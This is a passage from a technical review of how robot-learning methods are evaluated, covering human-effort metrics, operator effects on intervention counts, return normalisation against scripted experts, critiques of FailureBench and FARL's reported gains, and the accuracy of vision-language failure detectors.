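When several robots share a few operators, the number of people matters as well. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose return on human effort, which divides what the robots achieve by the time people spend helping them:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1+\text{total human helping time}}\right].$$

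$M$ is the number of people and $N$ is the number of robots. Two people helping for one step add 2 to the helping time. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

The added 1 can affect a comparison because its weight depends on the unit of time. In an example with four robots, two people and a reward of 1 per completed task, method C completes 40 tasks with 100 steps of human help, and method D completes 66 with 200. Measured in single steps, C scores higher, with $0.5\times40/101\approx0.20$ against $0.5\times66/201\approx0.16$ for D. Hoque and colleagues measure human time in hundreds of steps in their experiments. In that unit, if the 1 stays in the formula, D scores higher, with $0.5\times66/3=11$ against $0.5\times40/2=10$ for C. The 1 hardly matters when runs are long and involve a lot of help.

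The formula counts a step spent resetting a robot the same as a step spent steering it. Fleet-DAgger therefore separates steering from "hard resets", which a person has to perform when the robot can make no further progress. Its experiments report the number of hard resets and the time robots spend waiting for them, alongside the return on human effort. Reporting all three suits a benchmark of failures that need human intervention better than reporting a single ratio.

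In one experiment, four real arms pushed cubes to targets while two people helped. An arm needed a hard reset when its cube hit the boundary or moved into one of two corners that the arm couldn't reach. Fleet-DAgger's main algorithm sends people first to robots that need a reset, then to those whose next action is uncertain, and finally to those at risk of failing. It had a slightly higher return on human effort and slightly fewer hard resets than the alternatives. In simulations with 100 robots, the return was up to 8.8 times higher.

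Those simulations used ten trained programs in place of human supervisors. The model also assumes that all supervisors are equally skilled, that every hard reset takes the same time and that people can switch robots instantly. The last assumption makes $L$ zero in ThriftyDAgger's terms, which favours algorithms that often switch people between robots.

Helping robots quickly can also increase the number of failures, because a robot left idle after its first failure can't fail again. In a simulated task where a robot hand turns a cube, the main algorithm led to more hard resets than the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the robots weren't good enough to manage without help, so restarting them quickly gave them more opportunities to drop the cube.

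### Time between interventions

For a robot already at work, the average operating time between interventions is often easier to interpret than a share of steps, because a supervisor can use it to estimate how long the robot can run alone. In the earlier log, it is just under three minutes for method A and almost 17 minutes for method B. PAINT's 25,000 steps per reset would be about 42 minutes at ten steps per second. UniIntervene++'s human share can't be converted without the number of takeovers, since 0.77% could be many brief corrections or one long one.

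Reports also have to state whether the time between interventions is measured per robot or per helper. If each of 100 robots needs help every 100 minutes on average, somebody has to help about once a minute. If ten people share the work, each has to help about every ten minutes. In the card-game study, ThriftyDAgger's participants took over once every 44 time steps, although each of the three robots needed them only about once every 133.

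An average also doesn't show whether interventions were bunched together. Six interventions in an hour could come ten minutes apart, with time for other work in between, or all within the first five minutes, leaving the rest of the hour free. Publishing the time of each intervention would distinguish the two cases.

A run without interventions gives only a lower limit on the average time between them. Suppose a robot works for ten hours without help. If interventions occur at random at a constant rate, a robot that needs help every 3.3 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of such a run. The run is therefore reasonable evidence that the average is above 3.3 hours, but not that it is ten. The evidence is weaker if someone chose the best of several runs.

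### How the operator affects the count

When a human operator decides whether to take over, the number of interventions depends on the operator as well as the robot. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) says the operator judges when the robot has reached a "point of no return". The operator has to make this judgement early enough to prevent the failure. A cautious operator will take over in many situations the robot would have handled, and a less cautious one will let some failures happen.

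In a hypothetical example, a robot working without help would lose its puck in 10 of 100 episodes, each 500 steps long. Two operators supervise the same robot, and each takeover lasts 50 steps.

| | Cautious operator | Relaxed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 30 | 5 |
| Share of steps under human control | 3% | 0.5% |
| Failures prevented | 9 | 2 |
| Failures counted | 1 | 8 |

The intervention rate is six times as high with the cautious operator, and the failure count is one-eighth as high. Reporting only one of these figures would make the same robot look much better or worse. Adding takeovers and failures together doesn't solve the problem, since that gives 31 and 13 instead of 10.

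Having the robot request help reduces this effect but may not remove it. Ablett and colleagues' system, FIRE, stops the robot when its behaviour has looked unlike the demonstrations for several steps in a row. FIRE waits for more such steps next time if the operator thinks the robot would have succeeded, and for fewer if the operator had to stop the robot because FIRE missed a coming failure. The number of requests therefore gradually adjusts to the operator's caution. Somebody also has to keep watching for failures that FIRE misses.

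In human-in-the-loop training, the robot learns from the operator's corrections, so the operator's choices affect how it performs later. A cautious operator corrects the robot more often, which may produce a better policy and fewer later takeovers. But frequent takeovers also give the policy less practice on its own, which could increase later takeovers instead.

For wiping a whiteboard, HIL-SERL's human-controlled share was 30.5% in *UniIntervene* and 63.11% in *UniIntervene++*, although its success rate was 85% in both. The UniIntervene method's own share was 10.9% in both papers. Neither paper explains why HIL-SERL's share doubled. Differences between operators might be part of the reason, but changes to the task, the starting data or the length of training could also be responsible. A comparison between one paper's new method and the other paper's HIL-SERL figure could be off by a factor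 of two.

In a simulator, researchers could estimate how many failures the operator prevented. They could save the state at each takeover and later let the policy continue from there without help, several times if its actions are random. The fraction of these runs that fail would give the estimate. On a real arm, researchers can't restore exactly the same state, but the operator could follow a fixed rule, such as taking over only when the puck is within 2 cm of the edge. This would hold different methods to the same standard, though the number of prevented failures would remain unknown.

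## Scaling returns against an expert script

Alongside failures, FailureBench measures task performance by return. Returns from different tasks are on different scales, so researchers usually rescale them before averaging. They choose a reference policy, set its return to 100 and express every other return relative to it. FailureBench's reference is an expert script, a hand-written controller that solves the simulated task.

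### Why raw returns don't average

After fine-tuning, FARL's average return was 4,594 in Bounded Push and 1,227 in Obstructed Push. A plain average over tasks would mostly reflect Bounded Push because its returns are larger. A 10% improvement in Bounded Push would raise that average as much as a 37% improvement in Obstructed Push.

The gap can be wider in other benchmarks. *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) lists reference returns for four tasks with a simulated robot hand. An expert policy's return is 2,881 for opening a door and 12,794 for hammering a nail, compared with −57 and −275 for a random policy.

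These differences arise partly because designers choose how many points to award and partly because some tasks take longer than others. Meta-World addresses the first cause by capping its current reward at 10 per step in every task. The second remains, because a task that takes longer to solve leaves fewer steps at the full reward.

### Controllers written by hand

Meta-World includes an expert script for each of its 50 tasks. Farama Foundation's *Expert Trajectories* has sample code for the reaching task. The code repeatedly passes the current state to the script and carries out the action it returns, until the simulator signals success. A script for pushing might move the gripper to the puck, lower it and steer towards the target, with fixed rules for when to start each stage.

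A script is a convenient reference because it doesn't learn, so it has no training seeds, and anyone with the same software can rerun it and measure its return. It reads exact positions from the simulator, which gives it an advantage over a robot that has to find the puck with a camera.

"Expert" means only that the script solves the task. The Farama Foundation presents the scripts as a way to generate data for imitation learning, which requires reliable demonstrations but not the highest possible return. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026), a software library for sharing reinforcement-learning data, provides 50 Meta-World datasets recorded with scripted experts. It stores the total reward of each episode, so researchers can look up the scripts' returns on the original tasks.

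The script's return also depends on when the episode stops. Suppose a script averages 3 points per step for 60 steps and then solves the task. If the program stops there, as the sample code does, the return is 180. If the episode instead runs to step 500 with the puck still on the target, the script collects another 4,400 points, for a total of 4,580. A score is meaningful only if the script and the method under test follow the same stopping rule.

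### Two formulas

The simpler formula divides a method's return $R$ by the script's return:

$$100\,\frac{R}{R_{\text{script}}}.$$

The other first subtracts the return of a policy that chooses its actions at random:

$$100\,\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{script}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

The second form became common through the work of Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, a benchmark for learning from recorded data. D4RL's references are experts of several kinds, not always scripts. Suppose the script earns 1,500 and the random policy 500:

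| Policy | Return | Simple ratio | With random subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 1,500 | 100 | 100 |
| Method A | 1,200 | 80 | 70 |
| Method B | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| Random | 500 | 33 | 0 |

With the simple ratio, a robot that moves at random gets a third of the expert script's score. The formulas agree only if the random policy's return is zero or a method's return equals the script's.

The zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, and this affects the simple ratio. If a designer adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step and every episode lasts $T$ steps, all returns rise by $cT$. The second formula doesn't change, because the added terms cancel:

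$$100\,\frac{(R+cT)-(R_{\text{random}}+cT)}{(R_{\text{script}}+cT)-(R_{\text{random}}+cT)} = 100\,\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{script}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at each of $T$ steps changes the simple ratio to $100(R+cT)/(R_{\text{script}}+cT)$. With one extra point per step for 500 steps, method A's score rises from 80 to 85 and method B's from 60 to 70, although neither robot's behavior changes. Subtracting three points per step would bring the script's return to zero and leave the ratio undefined.

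The added constant cancels only if all episodes have the same length. Suppose method A's failures cut its episodes to an average of 300 steps, while the script and the random policy always run for 500. Method A then gains only 300 points from the constant, and its score under the second formula falls from 70 to 50. This could matter for FailureBench, where failures seem to end training episodes early.

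On a single task, both formulas rank methods in the same order if the script's return is positive and higher than the random policy's. Their averages over several tasks can give different rankings. Suppose that in a second task the script earns 1,000, the random policy 0, method A 500 and method B 740.

| Formula | Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
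| Simple ratio | B | 60 | 74 | 67 |
| With random subtracted | A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| With random subtracted | B | 40 | 74 | 57 |

Method B scores higher with the simple ratio, but method A scores higher with the second formula. Subtracting the random return narrows the range in task 1 from 1,500 points to 1,000, so the same difference in return produces a larger difference in score.

The second formula is usually the better choice, and a random policy is easy to run. In a benchmark of failures, though, random actions may break the vase. If the reward penalizes this, the random policy's return could be very low, which would raise the score of every method that earns less than the script. The return of an arm that stays still might be a better zero point.

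### What a score above 100 means

A score above 100 means that a method earned a higher average return than the reference, but the method may not be safer or succeed more often.

Speed alone can produce such a score. Suppose episodes last 500 steps, and the robot gets no reward until it solves the task and 10 points per step afterwards. A script that always succeeds after 100 steps gets 4,000 points. A policy that succeeds after 60 steps gets 4,400, which the simple ratio converts to a score of 110. If that policy fails to solve the task in one episode out of 20, its average is 4,180 points, so it scores 104.5 even though it is less reliable than the script.

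A high score can also mean that the reference expert is weak. Younis and colleagues trained six algorithms on recordings of an expert hammering a nail, and four scored above 130, including plain behaviour cloning at 131.5. Since behaviour cloning only imitates the recordings, the recorded expert was probably better than the reference expert. The published scores are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run.

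Different benchmarks assign a score of 100 to different returns, even for the same task. For half-cheetah, a task with a simulated running figure, *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives D4RL's expert return as 12,135, while *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 10,574 as the "optimal" return. If both versions of the task calculate reward the same way, a return of 10,574 scores 100 on the second scale but about 87 on D4RL's. Younis and colleagues' own half-cheetah expert achieves 1.34 times the return of D4RL's, and they warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

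"Expert" can mean different things within one benchmark. According to *Value Memory Graph* (2022), D4RL's expert for the robot hand tasks is a policy that learned from human demonstrations and then from its own practice, while the expert for the kitchen tasks is an estimate of the highest possible score. A method can score above 100 on the hand tasks by outperforming the policy, but it can do so on the kitchen tasks only if the estimate is too low.

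### FailureBench's missing reference

Li and colleagues set the script at 100 in their bar charts, which compare FARL with Uni-O4 and with two variants of FARL, but give raw returns in their table comparing FARL with established safe-learning methods. They don't state which formula they used for the charts or the script's raw return. The captions mention the script's performance but no random policy, so the simple ratio seems more likely. The workshop version doesn't settle this either.

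Readers can't identify the formula by combining the charts with the table, because each task has only one pair of numbers, FARL's score and its raw return. With the simple ratio, the script's return is the only unknown, so a reader could calculate it after measuring the bar. With the second formula, the random policy's return is also unknown, and many combinations of the two returns would produce the same bar.

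In Bounded Push, no policy can earn more than 5,000 if the reward never exceeds 10 per step and episodes last 500 steps. FARL's return of 4,594 would then scale to at least 92 under the simple ratio. The return of 1,227 in Obstructed Push is much harder to interpret without the script's return, because it would scale to 94 if the script earned 1,300 but only 27 if the script earned 4,500.

It is also unclear whether the reference script meets the failure rules that FailureBench adds. Li and colleagues used a scripted controller to demonstrate how to steer away from near-failures, but they don't state whether it was also the reference. If they used Meta-World's own push script, it may well push straight into a vase, because it was written for a table without one.

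The effect on the scores would depend on how a collision affects the return. Suppose the task again gives 10 points per step once the puck is on the target. The script goes through the vase and finishes after 100 steps, while the quickest safe route takes 150. If the collision doesn't reduce the return, the script earns 4,000 and the best safe policy 3,500, so no safe policy can score above 88. If the collision ends the episode, the script earns almost nothing, and any method that gets around the vase scores far above 100. Li and colleagues could resolve this by publishing the script's failure count alongside its return.

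### The 800% claim

Li and colleagues report that FARL outperforms the safe-learning methods by an average of over 800% across tasks. The claim rests on these average returns from three seeds:

| Task | FARL | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 4,594 | 421 | 95 | 156 |
| Bounded Soccer | 2,277 | 405 | 599 | 693 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,220 | 269 | −279 | −995 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,227 | 544 | 456 | 47 |

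A percentage improvement is the difference between two returns divided by the lower return. In Bounded Push, FARL's improvement over P3O is 4,719%, largely because P3O's return of 95 is so close to zero. In Obstructed Push, FARL's improvement over PPO-Lagrangian is 126%.

When the other method's return is negative, the calculation stops making sense. In Fragile Push Wall, it gives FARL an improvement of −1,256% over P3O and −424% over CPO, although FARL earned thousands of points more than either. If CPO had earned 1 point instead of −995, FARL's improvement would have been about 322,000%, even though CPO would have performed better.

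Li and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the average. Several methods are possible, with very different results:

| Calculation | FARL's improvement |
|---|---|
| Average the three competitors' returns in each task, then average the four improvements | 360% |
| The same, without Fragile Push Wall | 835% |
| Average all 12 separate improvements | 977% |
| Average all returns first, then calculate one improvement | 1,308% |

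The second calculation fits "over 800%" best, but it would leave out one of the four tasks. None of these percentages is a sound measure, because each depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. Adding one point to the reward at every step of 500-step episodes would reduce FARL's improvement over PPO-Lagrangian in Bounded Push from 992% to 453%.

Some of the positive averages are unstable too. Li and colleagues report PPO-Lagrangian's return in Bounded Push as 421 ± 841. If 841 is a standard deviation, at least one of the three runs must have had a negative return, because the standard deviation of three non-negative numbers averaging 421 cannot exceed 729.

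It is also unclear what the numbers measure. Li and colleagues define average return in their list of metrics as the mean *improvement* in episode reward after fine-tuning, whereas the table's caption calls the values average returns. The caption is the more natural reading. But if the values are improvements, CPO's −995 means that fine-tuning made the policy worse, and FailureBench may not have changed Meta-World's reward after all, though a percentage would be just as misleading.

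In the table, FARL leads the best of the three competitors by 683 to 4,173 points, depending on the task, and each lead is larger than the reported spread of either method. This is fairly good evidence that FARL scored much higher than the other methods as Li and colleagues ran them. It is weaker evidence for their suggestion of a "fundamental incompatibility" between standard safe-learning methods and pre-trained policies. Supporting that suggestion would require tests on more tasks and starting policies.

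Differences in return are still meaningful even when a return is negative, and dividing them by $R_{\text{script}}-R_{\text{random}}$ puts them on a common scale. If the script earned 4,000 more than a random policy in Fragile Push Wall, FARL's lead over CPO would be about 105 points. Percentages cause fewer problems when every return is well above zero, as with the 11.3% gain Li and colleagues report on the real arm, but they still depend on where zero is set.

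### When the reward changes

A reference return applies to only one version of the reward, and Meta-World has had two. For the first, V1, the designers wrote a pick-and-place reward and adapted it to the other tasks by removing steps. McLean and colleagues report that for some tasks, maximising the V1 reward would never produce a policy with a high success rate.

The second version, V2, has a largely separate reward for each task. Each combines conditions such as how close the gripper is to the object, and each condition has a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully satisfied. To require two conditions at once, the designers used the Hamacher product,

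$$H(a,b)=\frac{ab}{a+b-ab},$$

and multiplied the final result by 10. If both conditions have a value of 0.5, the product is 0.33 and the reward is about 3.3. Once $a$ reaches 1, the product equals $b$, so a satisfied condition no longer affects the reward. The designers wanted all 50 tasks to have similar scales, because large differences make it harder for one policy to learn several tasks.

V2 overwrote V1 without clear documentation, so papers that reported results "on Meta-World" could have used either. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributes the gap between its baseline results and the original results to the new rewards. McLean and colleagues later measured the effect by training three methods with each version. Each method had to learn ten tasks with a single policy, and the table shows the average success rates.

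| Method | In an earlier publication | Retrained with V1 | Retrained with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

In the earlier publication, MOORE led Soft Modularization by almost 17 percentage points. But Soft Modularization's result came from V1 and MOORE's from V2. When McLean and colleagues trained both with V2, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead.

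Rescaling the returns could not have prevented this mistake, because the reward affects what a robot learns as well as how many points it gets. Returns also differ in scale between versions. In the pick-and-place task, a solved state earns about 1,200 points per step in V1 and 10 in V2, so dividing a V2 return by the script's V1 return would give a score close to zero. Dividing by the script's return in the same version would fix the scale, but the two versions can still give different shares of the maximum for partial progress, such as gripping an object without lifting it.

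McLean and colleagues' revised software lets researchers choose either version. Li and colleagues don't say which one they used for FailureBench, so running a Meta-World script today might not reproduce their reference.

### Alternatives to a script

McLean and colleagues use the success rate, averaged over all tasks, as Meta-World's main score. It requires no reference policy, has the same range for every task and doesn't change when someone adds a constant to the reward. A success rate would also make FARL's 1,227 points in Obstructed Push easier to interpret, but Li and colleagues report none for their simulated tasks. However, success rates ignore speed and partial progress. Two policies that always succeed both score 100%, even if one takes five times as long. For FailureBench, safe completion would be more useful than either success or return alone, with the failure rule replacing the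 damage limit.

A trained policy can serve as the reference when nobody can write a good script. For a group of simulated movement tasks, *ANO* (2026) uses policies trained with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It takes their returns from one earlier paper and most of the random returns from another, which saves work but relies on all three papers using the same version of each task. Researchers could also train the reference under FailureBench's rules, so that it learned to avoid the vase. But its return would depend on the training length and seed, and a better algorithm might soon outperform it. Publishing the trained policy would at least keep the reference fixed.

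The EARL benchmark, in which resets are rare, includes a policy trained with frequent resets. That policy's score is a good reference for measuring how much performance a robot loses when resets become rare, but it is not an upper limit. In the mug task, the policy scored 0.80 and the best method with rare resets scored 0.98, or 122.5 on a scale where the policy's score is set to 100.

Human performance is a common reference for video games, and *ANO* uses it for Atari. For a robot arm, the obvious equivalent is a person steering the arm remotely. The reference score would depend on the controls and on how much the person had practised. A slow operator would also earn a low return, so a robot could score above 100 just by moving faster. But a person can avoid a vase without a special script, and the same operator could provide a reference on a real table.

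## Detecting and measuring failures on real robots

A simulator can apply a failure rule to exact positions and forces. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) counts a simulated arm as touching an object when it presses with more than 0.05 newtons, about the weight of a five-gram coin. No camera or observer could apply that rule on a real table. On a real robot, a sensor, a person or a trained model has to detect failures, and any detection mistakes affect the failure count.

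### Cameras, force sensors and people

On their real arm, Li and colleagues used a camera and software that located objects by shape and colour about five times per second. This works well for a puck that falls to the floor and stays there, but less well for short contacts. If the arm touches a vase for 0.05 seconds and the camera takes a picture every 0.2 seconds, only one touch in four coincides with a picture. A ball rolling at one metre per second moves 20 cm between pictures. The arm can also hide an object from the camera, and an error of one centimetre in the estimated position can make a near miss register as a collision.

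A force sensor in the wrist can respond much faster, but it measures only the load on the gripper. A puck jammed against a wall and a puck dragging on a rough table may give similar readings, and once the puck rolls away, the sensor registers nothing.

A person can recognise a broken glass without a threshold, but people have to agree on what counts as a failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes several collections of robot recordings with human labels. In ArmnetBench, an operator marks each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed. In RH20T, operators rate each recording from 0 to 9, where 0 means the robot malfunctioned and 1 means it finished but missed the goal. Neither scale records whether somebody had to step in afterwards.

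An observer who knows which method is running may also judge borderline cases more leniently. Researchers can hide the method's name and have two people label the same recordings. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, compares human and automated labels using an intraclass correlation coefficient for absolute agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls if one judge is consistently stricter than the other.

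### Models that judge recordings

Watching every attempt takes time, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take in images and text and output text. The model receives a recording and the robot's instruction and judges whether the attempt succeeded. FailBench tests how well 13 such models do this. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated, with 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. Three-quarters of the failures occurred naturally. In the rest, someone staged the mistake or altered a recording of a success.

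Navasardyan and colleagues score each model by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of failures detected} + \text{share of successes recognised}).$$

A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however many failures the test contains. Plain accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. RoboFAC-7B, a specialist failure detector, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test with 960 failures and 244 successes, but answering "failure" every time would have scored 79.7%. On a balanced sample of the same data, it detected all 30 failures but recognised only two of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

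The table shows five of the 13 models. The last column comes from 30 scripted kitchen episodes that all end in failure.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, average | Balanced accuracy, assembly tasks | Kitchen failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.58 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 | 53% |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.53 | 30% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 100% |

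Even the best model was wrong roughly one time in four. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. Such a detector would therefore probably be better at detecting a puck on the floor than a light touch on a vase.

The scores may overstate performance in everyday use, because Navasardyan and colleagues left out ambiguous categories such as ArmnetBench's "suboptimal". But Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The results also vary between runs. Gemini 3 Flash detected 12 of the 30 kitchen failures in the main comparison and 17 in a rerun for another experiment.

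That experiment cropped each recording to the area that decided the outcome. Cropping raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 wrong answers but making 160 right ones wrong. However, Gemini detected 15 of the kitchen failures from the cropped recordings, two fewer than from the full ones.

Navasardyan and colleagues also describe a bias towards calling attempts successful when the evidence is unclear. In one episode, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma-4-31B describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. The evidence for a general bias is fairly weak because it comes from an informal reading of one model's written reasoning, covering a small share of its errors. The specialist models RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B have the opposite bias and label almost every attempt a failure.

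In FailBench, the model judges whether the robot completed its task, not whether a person has to intervene. To count interventions, researchers would have to ask the model a different question, such as whether every object is intact and within reach, and measure its errors on that question separately.

### A detector trained on altered recordings

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tried to improve detection by training a general model, InternVL3-8B, on about 36,000 examples. Their detector checks plans before the robot moves and checks each step by comparing images taken before and after it.

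Real failures are scarce, so Pacaud and colleagues created artificial ones. In simulation, they changed the robot's movements, for example by leaving the gripper open. For real recordings, they either kept the images and changed the instruction so that the two no longer matched, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened. The real-robot part of the training data therefore contains mismatches between instructions and images instead of physical failures.

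Guardian's plain accuracy on completed steps was 77% to 86% on three real-world tests. Across four test sets, two of them from the training project, it recognised 91% of successful steps and detected 76% of failed ones, so it also tends to err towards judging steps successful. It detected 96% of failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state.

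Navasardyan and colleagues reproduced Guardian's results on the two FailBench sources that came from Pacaud and colleagues' own work. On the other 11 sources that include both successes and failures, Guardian's average balanced accuracy was 0.596, compared with 0.639 for InternVL3-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from. Guardian seems to have learned features of its training data that don't carry over to other robots and cameras.

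A detector's mistakes matter even more when the robot acts on them. Pacaud and colleagues used a detector to trigger retries on a real arm. In 60 undisturbed attempts per condition across three tasks, the robot succeeded 34 times without a detector, 28 times with the untrained model and 44 times with Guardian. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the drop from 34 to 28 to the untrained model's poor ability to tell success from failure. When a person moved or swapped objects during the attempt, successes rose from 9 of 60 without a detector to 25 with the untrained model and 38 with Guardian.

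### How errors distort a failure rate

Let $p$ be the true share of episodes with a failure, $d$ the share of failures that the detector finds, and $f$ the share of failure-free episodes in which it raises a false alarm. The measured failure rate is

$$m = dp + f(1-p).$$

Guardian's figures for completed steps give $d=0.76$ and $f=0.09$. If a detector had the same error rates for whole episodes, 1,000 episodes would give these results:

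| True failure rate | Failures detected | False alarms | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | 86 | 12.4% |
| 10% | 76 | 81 | 15.7% |
| 20% | 152 | 72 | 22.4% |
| 40% | 304 | 54 | 35.8% |

The measured failure rate is too high when failures are rare and too low when they are common. False alarms and missed failures cancel out at a true failure rate of about 27%. At a true rate of 5%, more than two-thirds of the alarms are false, even though the detector has a low false-alarm rate.

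Improvements look smaller than they are. If a new method cuts the true failure rate from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, the measured rate falls from 35.8% to 15.7%, a 56% reduction.

Researchers who know the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{d-f}.$$

For a measured rate of 15.7%, this gives $(0.157-0.09)/(0.76-0.09)=0.10$, the true rate. But the error rates have to be measured with the same robot, cameras and tasks. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and the false-alarm rate in a new laboratory is 12% instead of 9%. The measured rate is then 15.2%, and a correction using the old 9% gives 9.3%, almost twice the true rate.

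No single correction works if two methods fail in different ways. Suppose both fail in 40% of episodes. The detector finds 96% of method A's failures because they leave the scene unchanged, but only 61% of method B's, which put objects in the wrong place. With a false-alarm rate of 9%, the measured failure rates are 43.8% for A and 29.8% for B, so B wrongly appears to fail about a third less often. Having a person check a random sample of each method's episodes, including those without an alarm, would reveal the difference in detection rates.

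False alarms add up quickly when a program checks every step. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent steps, 63% of failure-free episodes would contain at least one. Requiring several positive steps in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also remove brief touches, which a camera taking five pictures per second already tends to miss. The same error rate would add only about one false step per episode to a count of failure steps, so a detector can be adequate for counting failure steps even if it is useless for counting episodes that contain a failure.

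### FARL on a real arm

FARL hands control to a recovery policy when it predicts a failure. Li and colleagues tested it on a Franka Emika Panda arm with three tasks. Fragile Push Wall and Bounded Soccer are real versions of the FailureBench tasks, with the soccer ball rolling on uneven turf. In Disturbed Push, the arm must push an object to a target while avoiding a decorative flower that a person keeps moving. FARL and the baseline, Uni-O4, each trained for 50 episodes per task.

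For each task, an operator first spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the arm to record 40 to 80 demonstrations of the task, recoveries and failures. To record failures, the operator steered the arm into accidents it was likely to have on its own. If a third of the recordings were failures, there were at least 13 per task, which is substantial compared with a training run of 50 episodes. As in simulation, the published failure count does not include these deliberate failures.

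During training, FARL had 73.1% fewer failures than Uni-O4 on average. The chart of these failures counts failure steps (state-action pairs), so the 73.1% can't be compared with the 43.6% reduction in failure episodes in simulation.

The number of accidents may have fallen by much more or much less than 73.1%. Suppose Uni-O4 loses the ball in 10 episodes and it stays out of bounds for 26 steps, or about five seconds, each time. That makes 260 failure steps. If FARL also loses the ball in 10 episodes, but somebody ends each episode after seven failure steps, it has 70 failure steps, which is 73.1% fewer. A person would have to fetch the ball 10 times with either method. Counting accidents would give the same reduction as counting failure steps if every episode ended at its first failure step, but Li and colleagues don't state whether this happened.

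A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many failures it is based on. A fall from 20 failed episodes out of 50 to five would be strong evidence, but a fall from four to one is also 75% and could easily be luck. Li and colleagues don't report repeating the real training runs with other seeds. In Disturbed Push, the result also depends on how the person moved the flower, and an operator who knew which method was running could have unintentionally made the task easier or harder.

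The direction of the result is still plausible, because FARL also had fewer failure episodes in simulation. Readers would need the number of failed episodes for each task to tell how much human work the method saved.

### Where the 11.3% gain comes from

Li and colleagues also report that FARL improved performance on the real arm by 11.3% on average. Their table of returns shows that this improvement is relative to FARL's starting policy.

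| Task | Method | Return before training | Return after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile Push Wall | Uni-O4 | 343.28 | 369.15 | 7.5% |
| Fragile Push Wall | FARL | 349.95 | 363.65 | 3.9% |
| Disturbed Push | Uni-O4 | 262.62 | 308.29 | 17.4% |
| Disturbed Push | FARL | 321.49 | 384.52 | 19.6% |
| Bounded Soccer | Uni-O4 | 512.79 | 615.97 | 20.1% |
| Bounded Soccer | FARL | 578.77 | 638.96 | 10.4% |

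For FARL in Fragile Push Wall, for example, the gain is $(363.65-349.95)/349.95=3.9\%$. The averages over the three tasks are

$$\text{FARL: } \frac{3.9+19.6+10.4}{3}=11.3\%, \qquad \text{Uni-O4: } \frac{7.5+17.4+20.1}{3}=15.0\%.$$

FARL's headline 11.3% improvement shows that it kept learning despite its safety checks, but Uni-O4, the baseline without failure avoidance, improved more on the same measure.

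FARL's final return was 24.7% higher than Uni-O4's in Disturbed Push and 3.7% higher in Bounded Soccer, but 1.5% lower in Fragile Push Wall, for an average lead of 9.0%. But FARL had started ahead in every task, by an average of 12.4%, so its average lead shrank during training.

The unequal starts are puzzling because both methods pre-train the task policy in the same way. FARL's recovery policy may already have been active when Li and colleagues measured the starting returns. In that case, the early lead is a real benefit of the method, and final returns are the fairer comparison. The lead could also be due to chance. The returns before training in Disturbed Push have standard deviations of 130 and 150. If each average came from 20 trials, the standard error of the difference would be about 44 points, so a gap of 59 would not be unusual. If Uni-O4 started low by chance, its 17.4% gain would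 also be exaggerated.

Li and colleagues don't give the number of trials. If they ran 20, as assumed above, FARL's final lead of 76 points in Disturbed Push would be almost three standard errors, which is fairly convincing. If they ran five, it would be about 1.4. Starting both methods from one saved policy, and measuring that policy once with the recovery policy and once without, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

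### Visible damage in the OopsieVerse trial

Balaji and colleagues also tried their approach on a real Franka arm, which had to shelve a cereal box and pour water near a laptop. For each task, they trained two policies in simulation, one on the demonstrations recorded without health bars and the other on the set that left out episodes with health below 95. Both policies received object positions as numbers and ran on the real arm without further training.

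Each policy had 10 trials per task. Balaji and colleagues pooled the two tasks, so each percentage is out of 20 trials.

| Outcome | Unfiltered demonstrations | Filtered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 14 (70%) | 15 (75%) |
| Completed safely | 1 (5%) | 13 (65%) |
| Unsafe behaviour | 15 (75%) | 3 (15%) |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 75% to 15%, a drop of 60 percentage points, or 80% in relative terms. Balaji and colleagues call this a 60% reduction.

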